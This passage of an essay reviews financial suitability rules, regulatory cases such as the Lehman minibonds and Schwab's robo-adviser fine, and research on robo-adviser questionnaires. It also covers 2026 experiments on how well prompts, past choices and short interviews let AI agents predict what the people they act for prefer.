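In the years before 2008, banks in Hong Kong sold "minibonds" to thousands of ordinary savers. These were complicated notes arranged by the American investment bank Lehman Brothers, although the name suggested small company bonds. The return depended on whether a group of well-known companies could pay their debts. Few buyers understood the risks they took on, including the risk that Lehman itself would fail. When it did in September 2008, the notes lost most of their market value. More than 40,000 people held minibonds or similar Lehman products, worth about HK$20 billion in total.

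Thousands of customers complained to the authorities, and many said that bank staff had presented the notes as a safe alternative to a deposit. But the banks had paperwork, including risk assessments and signed declarations that the customer had read about the risks and understood them. A signature doesn't show what the salesperson said beforehand, who suggested the answers or whether the customer read the page.

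Hong Kong's banking regulator responded by telling banks to record sales conversations and to have staff who were not selling the product assess the customer's risk profile. Both measures make sense only if a completed form is weak evidence of what a customer wants, particularly when the person helping to fill it in earns money from a certain result.

Courts have sometimes given signed forms much more weight. In an English case from 2010, the investment company Springwell sued JP Morgan Chase over heavy losses on Russian debt. Springwell had signed documents stating that it was not relying on the bank's advice. The Court of Appeal held the company to those statements, regardless of whether its managers had actually relied on the advice. Springwell belonged to a wealthy shipping family, and consumer law protects ordinary customers better. But the court's reasoning worried regulators in Hong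 Kong, where banks used similar clauses. Since 2017, brokers and banks there have had to promise in their client agreements that any product they recommend will be reasonably suitable, and no other clause may override that promise.

A record can also help the client, because when a firm sells a risky product to someone whose file describes them as cautious, the file is the best evidence against the firm. The SEC first used Regulation Best Interest in 2022, when it sued the brokerage Western International Securities and five of its brokers over sales of about $13 million of high-risk, unrated bonds to retirees and other customers. The bonds' issuer had gone bankrupt that spring. According to the SEC, the brokers did not understand the bonds well enough and recommended them to people whose recorded profiles did not fit.

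Whether a form protects the client depends largely on what it contains. If it records a specific fact that the firm must act on, such as "needs the money in 2027", the firm will find it harder to defend advice that ignores that fact. A general declaration that the client understands the risks mostly makes it harder for the client to complain later. A company that has its AI agent ask "Are you sure?" before every purchase would collect many confirmations that work like this general declaration.

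### What the duty achieves

Despite these failures, the duty seems to prevent some of the worst mismatches. A British case gives an example of such a mismatch. Between 2005 and 2010, NHFA, a subsidiary of the bank HSBC, advised elderly people on how to pay for long-term care. It sold them investment bonds that they were supposed to keep for at least five years. The customers were nearly 83 years old on average, and some were not expected to live that long. Outside reviewers checked a sample of customer files and found unsuitable sales in 87% of them.

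The customers' age, health and need for cash were enough to reveal the problem without a psychometric test. The duty to consider these facts gave the regulator grounds to act. In 2011 it fined HSBC £10.5 million, and the bank expected to pay about £29 million in compensation.

The minibond investors also recovered much of their money. In 2009, 16 banks agreed with Hong Kong's regulators to buy back the notes from eligible customers for 60% of their original value, or 70% for customers aged 65 and over. After the sale of the assets behind the notes in 2011, most of those customers had received between 85% and 96.5% of their investment. The banks did not admit wrongdoing, and part of the recovery came from assets that were worth more than people had feared. But the possibility that the banks had breached their duties when selling the notes gave them more reason to settle.

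Money returned years later is a poor substitute for good advice, especially for someone aged 83. Defenders of the rules would reply that the larger benefit comes from sales that firms never make because they would have to justify them. Nobody can count these directly, but the drop in sales of expensive annuities suggests that they exist. The Canadian data also partly fit this view, because clients who reported more tolerance for risk held more in shares. Advisers therefore took some account of the form, even if their own preferences also strongly influenced what clients held.

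People who buy without advice are a rough comparison group. Contracts for difference are bets on the price of a currency, share or other asset, usually made with a lot of borrowed money. European brokers sell most of them online without advice, so they have to check whether the customer understands the product but not whether it fits the customer's aims or finances. In 2018 ESMA reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on them.

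A suitability assessment might not have saved those customers. Many wanted to gamble, and some would have given whatever answers let them carry on. ESMA evidently thought that more questions would not be enough, since it restricted the product itself. It capped positions at 30 times the customer's own money for major currencies and twice that money for cryptocurrencies, and it required brokers to ensure that customers could not lose more than they had in their accounts.

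## Robo-advisers: turning answers into portfolios

A robo-adviser is an online service that turns questionnaire answers into a portfolio and manages it automatically. Betterment and Wealthfront introduced the service to ordinary American savers in 2010. By 2025 the industry managed more than $2 trillion (Yan, Wang and colleagues, *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, 2025). Robo-advisers resemble personal AI agents more closely than human advisers do, because the software can buy investments based on a client's answers without anyone checking whether those answers make sense.

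### One client's money

Suppose a client signs up with $100,000. Her answers to ten questions put her in the third of five risk categories, whose ready-made portfolio is 51% stocks and 49% bonds. The service buys a few funds in those proportions the same week.

From then on the service rebalances, trading to bring the portfolio back to its target. If stocks fall by 30% and bonds stay flat, her $51,000 in stocks shrinks to $35,700. Stocks are now only 42% of her remaining $84,700, so the service sells about $7,500 of her bonds and buys stocks in the middle of a crash, without asking her. This is useful discipline for a client who can stand the risk. But if her score was too high to begin with, each rebalancing restores a share of stocks that is too risky for her, whereas without it the crash would have left her with a lower share.

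A service could get the figure of 51% from Merton's textbook rule, which divides the expected extra return by risk aversion times variance. Suppose stocks beat cash by 5% a year on average and their returns have a standard deviation of 18%, so the variance is 0.0324. For a client with a risk aversion of 3, the rule gives:

0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0324) ≈ 51%

For a client with a risk aversion of 6, it gives about 26%. The same 30% fall would cost the first client about $15,300 and the second about $7,800, so a service that gave the cautious client the first client's portfolio would roughly double the cautious client's loss.

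The model behind the rule also puts a price on such mistakes:

yearly cost = ½ × risk aversion × variance × (actual share − right share)²

Giving the cautious client the bold portfolio is as bad for her as losing 0.64% of her money every year for certain. The opposite mistake is equivalent to a yearly loss of 0.32% for the bold client, so a service that cannot tell which kind of client it has should lean towards caution.

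The other two numbers in the rule come from the service. If it forecasts an extra return of 4% instead of 5%, the bold client's share in stocks falls from 51% to 41%, although nothing about her has changed. Services' forecasts vary widely. Better Finance's *Robo advice 2021 Report* (2021), from a European investors' association, compared the portfolios that several services recommended to the same imaginary young client, and their expected growth ranged from 1.90% to 11.69% a year. Some of that gap reflects riskier portfolios, but the client could not have told how much.

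### Most of the answers hardly matter

In 2016 Tertilt and Scholz examined 13 robo-advisers, seven in Germany and three each in Britain and the United States. They compared the answers each service collected with the risk profile and portfolio it produced. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarises the results. On average, the services asked fewer questions than human advisers, and some of the questions had no effect on the risk assessment. Most of the questionnaires also fell short of the usual standard for how well answers to different questions agree. Because a form may ask about things as different as feelings about loss and the date of retirement, the answers need not agree, so this fault is less serious than it sounds.

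Scherer and Lehner (2022), in *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, tested the same idea on a much larger scale. In June 2021 they used software to fill in the forms of 16 German services with different combinations of answers, and collected about 243,000 recommendations. They calculated how much each answer affected the recommended share in stocks. At 12 of the services, the most influential question was about attitude to risk. At nearly all of them, the answers to the three most influential questions predicted the portfolio almost as well as the whole form did. Three services ignored everything except attitude to risk.

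All 16 asked how much the client wanted to invest, but the amount rarely changed the recommendation much. Some of these questions may serve other purposes, such as meeting the legal duty to ask about a client's finances. But clients can't tell which answers affect the recommendation, so someone who reports a low income may assume that the service has made her portfolio safer because of it.

Twelve of the 16 services offered ten or fewer portfolios. Depending on the service, the most cautious portfolio held from 0% to 30% in stocks and other risky assets, and the riskiest held from 63% to 100%. A client who gave every service the most risk-tolerant answers possible would still have received quite different portfolios.

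Scherer and Lehner are more troubled by what the services never asked. Their example is a young government employee whose future salary makes up 90% of her wealth and is about as safe as a government bond. Even if she is very cautious, she could sensibly put all her savings in stocks, because stocks would still be only a tenth of her wealth. None of the services collected enough information to work this out. Scherer and Lehner suspect the firms have a commercial reason not to ask, since a nervous client would find such advice strange and a court might too. I think the firms have a point only if the client judges her savings separately from her salary, which many people do.

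### The same client at 53 services

In Scherer and Lehner's data, clients' answers explained about 82% of the variation in the share of stocks that the average robo-adviser recommended, far more than client characteristics explained among the Canadian human advisers. Some of this difference is expected, because a program recommends the same portfolio whenever it gets the same answers, while thousands of human advisers would recommend different ones. But it suggests that robo-advisers apply their own rules consistently.

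The rules themselves vary a great deal from firm to firm. For Boreiko and Massarotti (2020), in *Risk Profiles and Robo-Advised Portfolios*, the test was to take three imaginary clients to 53 services, 25 in the United States and 28 in Germany. All three were 48-year-old men with the same income who were saving for retirement, but they differed in their attitude to risk. The recommended share in stocks came out as follows:

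| Client | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| Moderate | 14% | 56% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 18% | 73% | 100% |

The averages are in the right order, so the services responded to the client's attitude. But the differences between the three clients explained only 28% of the variation among the 159 recommendations. A conservative client could end up with more in stocks at one firm than an aggressive client at another.

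The imaginary clients may have made the services look worse than they are. All three were saving for retirement but gave a horizon of three to five years, which is odd for someone aged 48. One service might have focused on the short horizon and another on the long-term goal. A real client might have noticed the contradiction, or the service might have asked about it.

The products a firm offered also mattered. Boreiko and Massarotti measured what share of each firm's available investments were stock funds or other equity products. For the conservative client, a firm whose share was 10 percentage points higher recommended holding about 8 percentage points more in stocks. The link was much weaker for the other two clients. Part of the link arises because a firm that sells only stock funds cannot recommend bonds, but such a firm should still have told the conservative client to go elsewhere.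 These services have largely removed the individual adviser's preferences from the advice, but they now apply the firm's preferences to every client.

### The order of the answers

A form can also change what clients say. Yan and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a Chinese robo-adviser whose 11-question survey gives each client a score between 18 and 89. A score of 69 or more puts a client in the boldest of five categories. Half of the 7,141 participants saw the most cautious answer to each question listed first, and the other half saw the boldest answer first. The questions and answers were otherwise identical.

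Putting the bold answers first raised the average score by 3.35 points and the share of clients in the boldest category from 48% to 57%. In an earlier survey of experienced American investors, Yan and colleagues had found a similar effect on questions of opinion but almost none on questions of fact, such as age and education. People who are unsure seem more likely to take one of the first answers they see than people who know their answer and look for it in the list.

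The change carried over to real purchases. Among clients who bought automated portfolios, those who had seen the bold answers first put an average of 3,280 yuan more into the riskiest strategy. The average purchase was 27,840 yuan. The estimate of the increase is imprecise and only just statistically significant. Clients who saw the bold answers first were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any automated portfolio. Yan and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't buy because they found the suggested strategy too risky.

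If so, those clients corrected the form's mistake themselves, which they could do because this service needs their approval for each trade. Yan and colleagues expect the effect on investments to be larger in the United States, where services usually trade automatically after the client signs up. A firm that earns more from risky products could also exploit the effect by changing only the form's layout, and its records would show that every client had chosen the answers freely.

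### Schwab's cash

An accurate score does not protect clients if the firm has its own reasons for choosing the matching portfolio. In June 2022 three subsidiaries of the American broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million over the company's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Unlike most competitors, the service charged no advisory fee, but Schwab earned revenue from the cash it required clients to hold. That cash made up between 6% and 29.4% of their money, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

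Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. The SEC found that Schwab had set the amount for business reasons, partly to make up for not charging a fee, as Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reported. Schwab's own analyses showed that the cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

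A charge is easy to hide in a cash holding because holding cash looks prudent. A client who had chosen a cautious answer would probably assume that her answer was the reason for the cash. If the rest of her portfolio earned 4% a year more than the cash, a 15% cash holding would cost her 0.6% of her portfolio a year, compared with the average fee of 0.35% among American robo-advisers in Boreiko and Massarotti's sample.

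The problem lay in the step from category to portfolio, so better questions would not have helped. Clients never see that step, and an outsider would need the firm's internal documents to know why it chose a particular figure. A shopping agent that earns commissions could similarly hide a preference for certain sellers by giving "reliable delivery" a high weight that favours them.

### What happened to clients

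Despite these faults, robo-advisers seem to have helped many of the people who used them. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. The tool loaded a client's existing stocks, calculated the mix with the best expected return for its risk, and let the client place all the trades with one click. It could also add as many as 15 widely traded stocks that the brokerage had picked.

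Clients who held very few stocks gained the most. Those with only one or two roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who held more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. They traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns did not improve.

The tool also reduced some common mistakes. Investors tend to sell stocks that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen, and this tendency weakened by about 30% after clients used the tool.

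Comparing clients before and after they try a portfolio tool can mislead, because they may already have decided to sort out their investments. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore studied a round of phone calls in which the brokerage's staff promoted the tool. They compared clients who used it during the call with clients who missed a call from staff that same day. Again, clients with few stocks bought more of them and made fewer of the usual mistakes, but the fall in volatility disappeared. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, since everyone in the first group had agreed to try the tool, while the second included anyone who had missed a call.

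In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), Rossi and Utkus studied a larger American service, Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. It combines automated portfolios with some human contact, charges at most 0.30% a year and relies mainly on cheap index funds. People who had managed their own investments moved into index funds when they joined. They took less risk from betting on particular companies, and their returns improved relative to the risk they took.

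Bianchi and Brière studied a robo-adviser for employee savings plans in France. It proposed a portfolio and sent an alert whenever the saver's holdings drifted too far from the target, but left the decisions to the saver. Savers who used it were more attentive to their accounts, stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns. An early version of the research estimated the gain at 3 to 4 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk. That is a large gain for rebalancing to produce, and the data covered only 2016 to 2018, so it would be unwise to count on it over a whole career.

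Bianchi and Brière also calculated that savers would have earned only slightly more if the service had rebalanced for them automatically. Leaving people in control therefore cost them little on average, but the data cover two fairly calm years and don't show how many savers would follow an alert to buy stocks in a crash.

### Would any sensible portfolio have done as well?

These studies are good evidence for automated advice. They are much weaker evidence that the services benefited clients by finding out what they wanted.

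The Indian tool is the clearest case. Clients could specify a risk level or target return, but they did so in fewer than 5% of cases. In the rest, the tool recommended the same mix it would have given anyone with the same stocks. Its benefits must have come almost entirely from spreading money over more companies and making it easy to trade sensibly. Vanguard did ask its clients about their goals and risk tolerance, but moving from a few individual stocks to a cheap index fund is good for almost everybody. The French service used a target for each saver, but the study gives clearer evidence for the value of sticking to a target than for the value of having the right one.

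The textbook model suggests why diversification might matter more than measuring risk tolerance accurately. Take the bold client from earlier, with a risk aversion of 3 and 51% in stocks. If she holds a few companies with a standard deviation of 30% instead of a broad fund with 18%, and expects the same return, the extra risk is as bad for her as losing about 2.3% a year. If she sensibly reduces her holding because of the risk, the loss is still about 0.8%. Giving her the cautious client's portfolio is equivalent to losing 0.32%. These numbers depend on the invented volatilities, but under these assumptions an adviser who knows nothing about her and buys a broad fund helps her more than one who measures her risk tolerance perfectly and lets her keep a few stocks.

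The model leaves out some of the worst outcomes, though. It assumes the client keeps her portfolio, but a client with too much in stocks may sell at the bottom of a crash. It also doesn't account for risk capacity, so someone like the house buyer could lose far more than 0.64% from a bad match.

A firm could test how much knowing the client helps by randomly giving some clients the portfolio their answers called for and others a standard portfolio for a typical client of their age. It could then compare how many in each group sold in the next crash and how satisfied they were several years later. None of these three studies did this. Until someone does, an AI agent's developer should not take a robo-adviser's good results as proof that short questionnaires work.

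### Learning after the first form

A questionnaire at sign-up measures the client once, with a good deal of error, and she may change afterwards. Researchers have designed services that keep learning about the client, but so far these are mathematical models, not products with a track record.

The first, by Alsabah and colleagues in *Robo-advising* (2019), learns from the portfolios a client picks. A simplified version runs the textbook rule backwards:

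risk aversion = expected extra return ÷ (chosen share in stocks × variance)

With the earlier figures, a client who picks 40% in stocks appears to have a risk aversion of 3.9. Suppose she picks 25% and 55% on two other occasions, in similar market conditions. Those choices imply risk aversions of 6.2 and 2.8. Alsabah and colleagues assume that people follow their true preferences only on average, so the service should not rely on any one choice. The average of the three estimates is 4.3, which gives a portfolio with 36% in stocks.

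Asking the client for another choice makes the estimate more accurate but takes up her time. If the service doesn't ask, it may act on an outdated estimate. The design tries to balance accuracy against the client's time. It also allows her risk aversion to vary with market conditions, so her choices in a boom may not show how much risk she wants to take in a slump.

A client's choice also reflects the returns she expects. If she thinks stocks will beat cash by 8% a year instead of 5%, picking 40% implies a risk aversion of 6.2, not 3.9. The service would mistake her optimism for a higher tolerance for risk. And if it learns that she always wants to sell in a slump, it may get better at helping her do so. Alsabah and colleagues note that Betterment's clients tended to take more risk after the market had done well.

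Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, deal with this second problem by having the service question what the client tells it. In their model, her risk aversion changes over time, and Capponi (2023), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, a set of slides on the same work, splits it into three parts:

risk aversion = age factor × personal factor × economic factor

The age factor rises as she approaches the end of her investment period. The personal factor covers events in her life, and the economic factor covers the state of the economy. For example, suppose she starts with a risk aversion of 3, losing her job multiplies it by 1.3, and a recession then multiplies it by 1.5. Her risk aversion would now be 5.85, so the rule would cut her stocks from 51% to about 26%.

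The service learns about such changes only when it contacts her. If it asks rarely, it may not hear about the lost job for months, but if it asks often, her answers may mostly reflect recent market moves. With a standard deviation of 18% a year, a typical month's return is about 5 percentage points above or below average. Over a year the ups and downs partly cancel, so the average monthly return is typically only 1.5 points above or below its long-run average. An answer that reflects the whole year should therefore be less distorted than one that reflects the past month. The best interval depends on how quickly her life changes and how strongly she reacts to the market.

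Capponi and colleagues also argue that the service should partly resist a client who wants to leave the market in a recession, because stocks then tend to offer a better return for their risk. If the service in the example ignored the recession factor but kept the job-loss factor, it would put about 40% of her portfolio in stocks instead of 26%.

This improves the expected results in the model. As with the crash investor, whether it serves the client depends on whether her fear is a passing reaction or a real change in what she wants. Personal and economic factors are also hard to separate in practice, since people often lose their jobs because of a recession. A service that adjusts a client's answers should at least tell her that it does so and by how much.

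### A business with thin margins

Robo-advisers have little money to spend on getting to know small clients. At a fee of 0.35%, someone with $10,000 pays $35 a year. Boreiko and Massarotti cite a 2018 estimate by Morningstar that a robo-adviser spent about £300 to win a client who then brought in £70 a year. At that rate, it needed more than four years to recover the cost. They also mention that the Dutch bank ABN AMRO closed its German service, Prospery, because it was not profitable enough.

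Large American firms have also given up on robo-advice. In 2024 JPMorgan Chase shut its automated investing service, and Goldman Sachs transferred its service's clients to Betterment. Ellevest, which had built a robo-adviser for women, transferred its clients to Betterment in 2025. These transfers create another elicitation problem. The new firm can keep a client's old risk category, which may mean something different on its own scale, or ask her to fill in another form. Either choice may change her portfolio without any change in her goals or circumstances.

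Newer services are replacing the fixed form with AI. On October 6, 2026, the American investing platform M1 launched M1 Advisor, which has no human advisers and charges no advisory fee through 2027. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) describes it as a bet on households too small for traditional firms. After the Schwab case, clients have good reason to ask how M1 makes money, though the free period does not mean that there is a hidden charge.

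An AI adviser could question clients at length for very little money. It could ask the government employee about her salary, or ask a nervous client what she did in the last crash, and follow up when an answer makes no sense. But the German services already collected more answers than they used, so an AI adviser that asks fifty good questions and then picks from the same seven portfolios would be little improvement.

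## How well prompts, past choices and interviews inform an AI agent

Unlike a robo-adviser, which can use only the answers its form allows, an agent built on a language model can use almost anything a person gives it, such as a paragraph of instructions, a list of past decisions or a chat transcript. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how much these inputs help an agent make the choices its principal would have made.

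### Thirteen lotteries

Ellis and Huang, who came up with the example of the traveller to Washington, compared instructions with past choices. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026, excluded those who had pasted text into their instructions or written nothing useful (one wrote only "select A"), and analysed the results of the remaining 267.

Each person first chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote a prompt, a free-form instruction telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. They had to stay on the writing screen for at least a minute and could look back at their earlier choices. Finally, they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs that resembled the first set, without knowing that anyone would compare these choices with an agent's. One randomly drawn decision determined each person's bonus, and it could be one an agent had made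 for them, so they had a good reason to instruct the agent well.

Ellis and Huang gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 either a person's first 13 choices or their prompt, and had it predict the person's 13 new choices. They also ran an agent that had no information about the person.

| What the agent knew | Match rate | Correct predictions out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
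| The person's written prompt | 71% | 9.2 |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |

The three-point lead of choices over prompts is statistically reliable, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Both inputs helped surprisingly little. Compared with having no information, the prompt helped the agent get less than one more question right, and the full list of choices only slightly more than one.

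The uninformed agent did so well because people make many of the same choices. Two of the 13 pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. Nearly everyone chooses the same way in such pairs. If the uninformed agent got both of these right, it was right on about 59% of the other 11. The prompt raised that to about 66%, and past choices raised it to about 70%. The information therefore helped more on the pairs where people differ.

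A match rate can therefore overstate how well an agent knows what a person wants. If 90% of travellers prefer a direct flight, an agent that books direct flights for everybody has a match rate of 90% without knowing anything about them. It fails the travellers with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from being asked. A developer who reports a match rate should also report the same agent's score when it has no information about the person.

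No agent could have reached 100%, because people contradict themselves. Ellis and Huang took four of the five hard pairs in their first set from Agranov and Ortoleva. In that earlier experiment, students seem to have picked their usual lottery only about 81% of the time on difficult pairs. If that were the limit on all 11 harder questions, the best possible match rate overall would be about 84%. The prompt would then have closed about a third of the gap between 65% and 84%, and the past choices nearly half. This estimate is rough, because the two experiments used different people and different stakes, but it makes the gains look more substantial.

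### Two choices or a better paragraph

An agent that saw two of a person's earlier choices did about as well as one that read the prompt, as long as the two choices came from pairs on which people disagree. Two choices from easy pairs raised the match rate only from 65% to 68%. Further choices helped, but each added less than the one before. This is plausible for decisions about risk, because one or two answers give a fair idea of whether someone is cautious or bold, which is the most useful thing to know for such decisions.

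Claude also seems to have made good use of the choices. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model to them, estimating each person's risk aversion, and it matched 75% of the new choices, not statistically different from Claude's 74%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results to Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, but a more capable model probably couldn't have learned much more from the same 13 answers.

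The choices in this experiment were unusually reliable evidence of people's preferences, though, because people had made them alone, a few minutes earlier, for real money and in the same kind of problem that the agent would face. A brokerage account is much less reliable, because what a client owns may reflect her adviser's preferences or her own inertia.

The prompts did worse mainly because people found it hard to write informative ones. To show this, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each person, based on that person's first 13 choices and the same instructions the person had received. An agent given these prompts matched 73% of the new choices, about as many as an agent given the choices themselves.

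The AI-written prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. If someone writes, "Go for the highest prize if the chance is decent," the agent must decide what counts as a decent chance, just as the travel agent had to decide how long a wait "cheapest" allowed. A more useful prompt might read, "Take the safer lottery unless the other one pays at least a fifth more on average."

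But Claude's job was easier than it seems, because it could write the prompt as a summary of the 13 choices. Its success shows that a paragraph can hold the necessary information, but not that people could have written that paragraph by introspection. The gap between the two agents tended to be smaller when people's prompts resembled Claude's, but the resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in that gap. Not every model is good at writing such summaries. Prompts written by GPT-5.4 led to a match rate of only 71%, although GPT-5.4 reached 74% with Claude's prompts.

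The principal can read an AI-written summary, which is an advantage over a raw list of choices. For example, someone who sees "takes the safer lottery unless the other pays at least a fifth more" can object that a tenth more would be enough.

### People who break the textbook rule

Some people were much harder to predict than others, especially those who made the kind of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The questions below use odds from Ellis and Huang's experiment, but the prizes are invented.

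| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 |
| Question 2 | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |

Many people take the certain $30 in question 1 but the 20% chance of $40 in question 2. This breaks expected utility theory, the textbook account of rational choice under risk. In that theory a person attaches a value *u* to each prize, with nothing worth zero, and picks the lottery with the highest average value. The conditions for choosing the safer option are:

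question 1: *u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(40)

question 2: 0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.2 × *u*(40)

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives the first line, so anyone who takes the safer option in one question should take it in the other. Economists call switching from the safer option in question 1 to the riskier one in question 2 the common ratio effect, because question 2 divides both chances of winning by four.

The common consequence effect is similar. The person first chooses between a certain $30 and a lottery with a 75% chance of $30, a 20% chance of $40 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options include a 75% chance of $30, and replacing that shared $30 with $0 turns the pair into question 2. According to the theory, the shared part should not affect the choice. Yet people often take the certain $30 in the first pair and the riskier option in question 2.

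Ellis and Huang checked each person's first 13 choices for four such switches, in either direction. A quarter of people made none, and for them prompts and choices were about equally informative. Each additional switch was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the choices. For someone who switched all four times, the match rate was about seven points higher for the choices than for the prompt.

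Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. A person who follows the textbook rule only needs to say how much each extra dollar is worth to them. Someone who is also drawn to certainty has to explain how strong that attraction is and when it stops, which they may never have noticed. Their choices reflect the attraction even if they never explain it.

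Some of them may instead have been choosing carelessly. A person who answered every question at random would switch in about half the comparisons, and neither their instructions nor their past choices would help predict their answers. Carelessness could therefore explain why both match rates fell, but not why the prompt's fell further. Ellis and Huang's explanation seems more likely, although the evidence is only a correlation.

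### Whether to believe the words or the record

The choices were more informative than the prompt for 46% of people, less informative for 28%, and equally informative for the rest. An agent would benefit from knowing which group the person it works for belongs to, and asking them is the obvious way to find out.

Ellis and Huang asked people, after they had written their prompt, whether an agent should use that prompt or their past choices. Excluding ties, 56% picked the input that worked better for them, which is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone had picked their past choices, 62% (46 of 74) would have picked the better input.

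The test was hard because the two agents disagreed on only about a quarter of the new pairs (three in 13). Which agent did better for a given person was partly luck, so even someone with excellent self-knowledge would sometimes have picked the wrong one. Still, people's beliefs were clearly inaccurate. On average, those who chose to rely on their prompt expected it to do better, but it did worse. Those who chose to rely on their past choices were right about which was better but greatly overestimated the difference.

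An agent given both a prompt and past choices has to decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. The average gap between the two inputs implies that the past choices were right in about 57% of Claude's conflicts, so Claude leaned towards the slightly worse guide. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference between the models to how the two companies train them, which is possible, but the models differ in many other ways.

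Models can rely far too much on what people say when those people have a reason to mislead. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 people from a Chinese university played a game against AI agents. Both sides gained by cooperating, but each could gain more by betraying a partner who cooperated. Players could chat with the agent before each round, and many said what they would do. Eight freely downloadable models, including versions of Qwen and Gemma, then predicted the players' decisions.

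Zhang and colleagues scored the predictions by how often a model gave a higher probability of cooperation to a round in which the player cooperated than to one in which the player did not. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored 80% when they saw only the record of earlier decisions, 70% when they saw only the conversations and 79% when they saw both. Players who announced a move they had not yet made in that game kept their word 40% of the time. The models put the probability of that move at 13% before reading the announcement and 69% after, so the announcements were informative but the models gave them too much weight.

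A principal has much less reason to deceive their own agent than these players had to deceive an opponent, so the numbers don't apply to shopping or investing. But people also sincerely state plans that they then fail to follow. If an investor sincerely says "I won't touch this money for twenty years" but has emptied three previous savings accounts, an agent should still give some weight to that history.

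### Why words do better for taste

Written descriptions seem more useful for predicting what someone likes. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared free-form descriptions of users' preferences with collaborative filtering, a common method that predicts what someone will like from records of people with similar tastes. The descriptions led to substantially better predictions for users with little history and remained competitive as histories grew. Combining the two worked best. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) points out that a written profile also gives people some control over a recommender, because they can see what it assumes about them.

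Differences between the tasks could explain why this result seems to contradict Ellis and Huang's. Two lottery choices can show whether someone is cautious or bold, but taste in films has many more dimensions. If a person gives a science-fiction film five stars, a recommender can't tell whether she liked the spaceships, the director or the slow pace. A statement like "I love slow science fiction and can't stand musicals" provides more information than several ratings would, and rules out hundreds of films. Ordinary language also has far more words for describing films than for describing the difference between a 20% and a 25% chance.

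People may also give an agent better information when they describe something they have tried than when they make up a rule for the future. Someone who complains in a hotel review about noise from the bar is reporting a memory. Someone who instructs an agent how to choose hotels has to foresee that noise will matter, and may not think of it until noise has spoiled a stay. The lottery players had just made 13 choices, but they still had to turn them into a policy for questions they had not seen. If this is right, an agent could learn more from three old reviews than from a careful paragraph about what the person wants next time.

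To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would have to collect both instructions and reviews from the same people for the same kind of decision. Until then, the best evidence that people know their own taste comes from questions that require neither instructions nor reviews. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used data from the film website MovieLens, which had asked members how many stars they expected to give particular films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day after making the prediction.

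The members' guesses correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the website's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding a member's guess about a film to all the data the recommenders used reduced the average squared error by 26%. The member's guesses about other films did not give the same improvement, so the useful knowledge was about the specific film. Perhaps the trailer had put the member off, or a friend with similar taste had loved the film.

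People who had predicted four stars may have later given four stars to be consistent, much as Ariely and colleagues' students stuck to their first price. Chen and colleagues checked this with films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. The new guess could not have influenced the old rating, and the two still had a correlation of 0.67. But for these old and heavily rated films, the machines predicted ratings as well as the members did, or better.

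The 551 cases were also a small and unusual fraction of the 26,020 guesses members made, because people rarely watch a film they expect to hate. Most members did not want to be asked, and they ignored 98.8% of the three million requests. An agent cannot ask its principal about every film or fund, but it could ask about the two or three it is choosing between.

### Five minutes about books

A conversation might combine the advantages of these methods, since the agent can ask about past experiences and follow up on vague answers. Anthropic tried this with its own employees in *Project Swap* (2026). People in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then traded books for them with other people's agents, to try to get them a summer read they would enjoy.

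As a test of how well the agents understood their principals, each participant and their agent also ranked the same ten books by the participant's interest. After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with about 22 expected from guessing.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is less impressive as a basis for choosing someone's book. Suppose that the agent's estimates and the person's real interest both follow bell curves. A match rate of *m* on pairs then corresponds to a correlation of:

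correlation = sin(180° × (*m* − 0.5))

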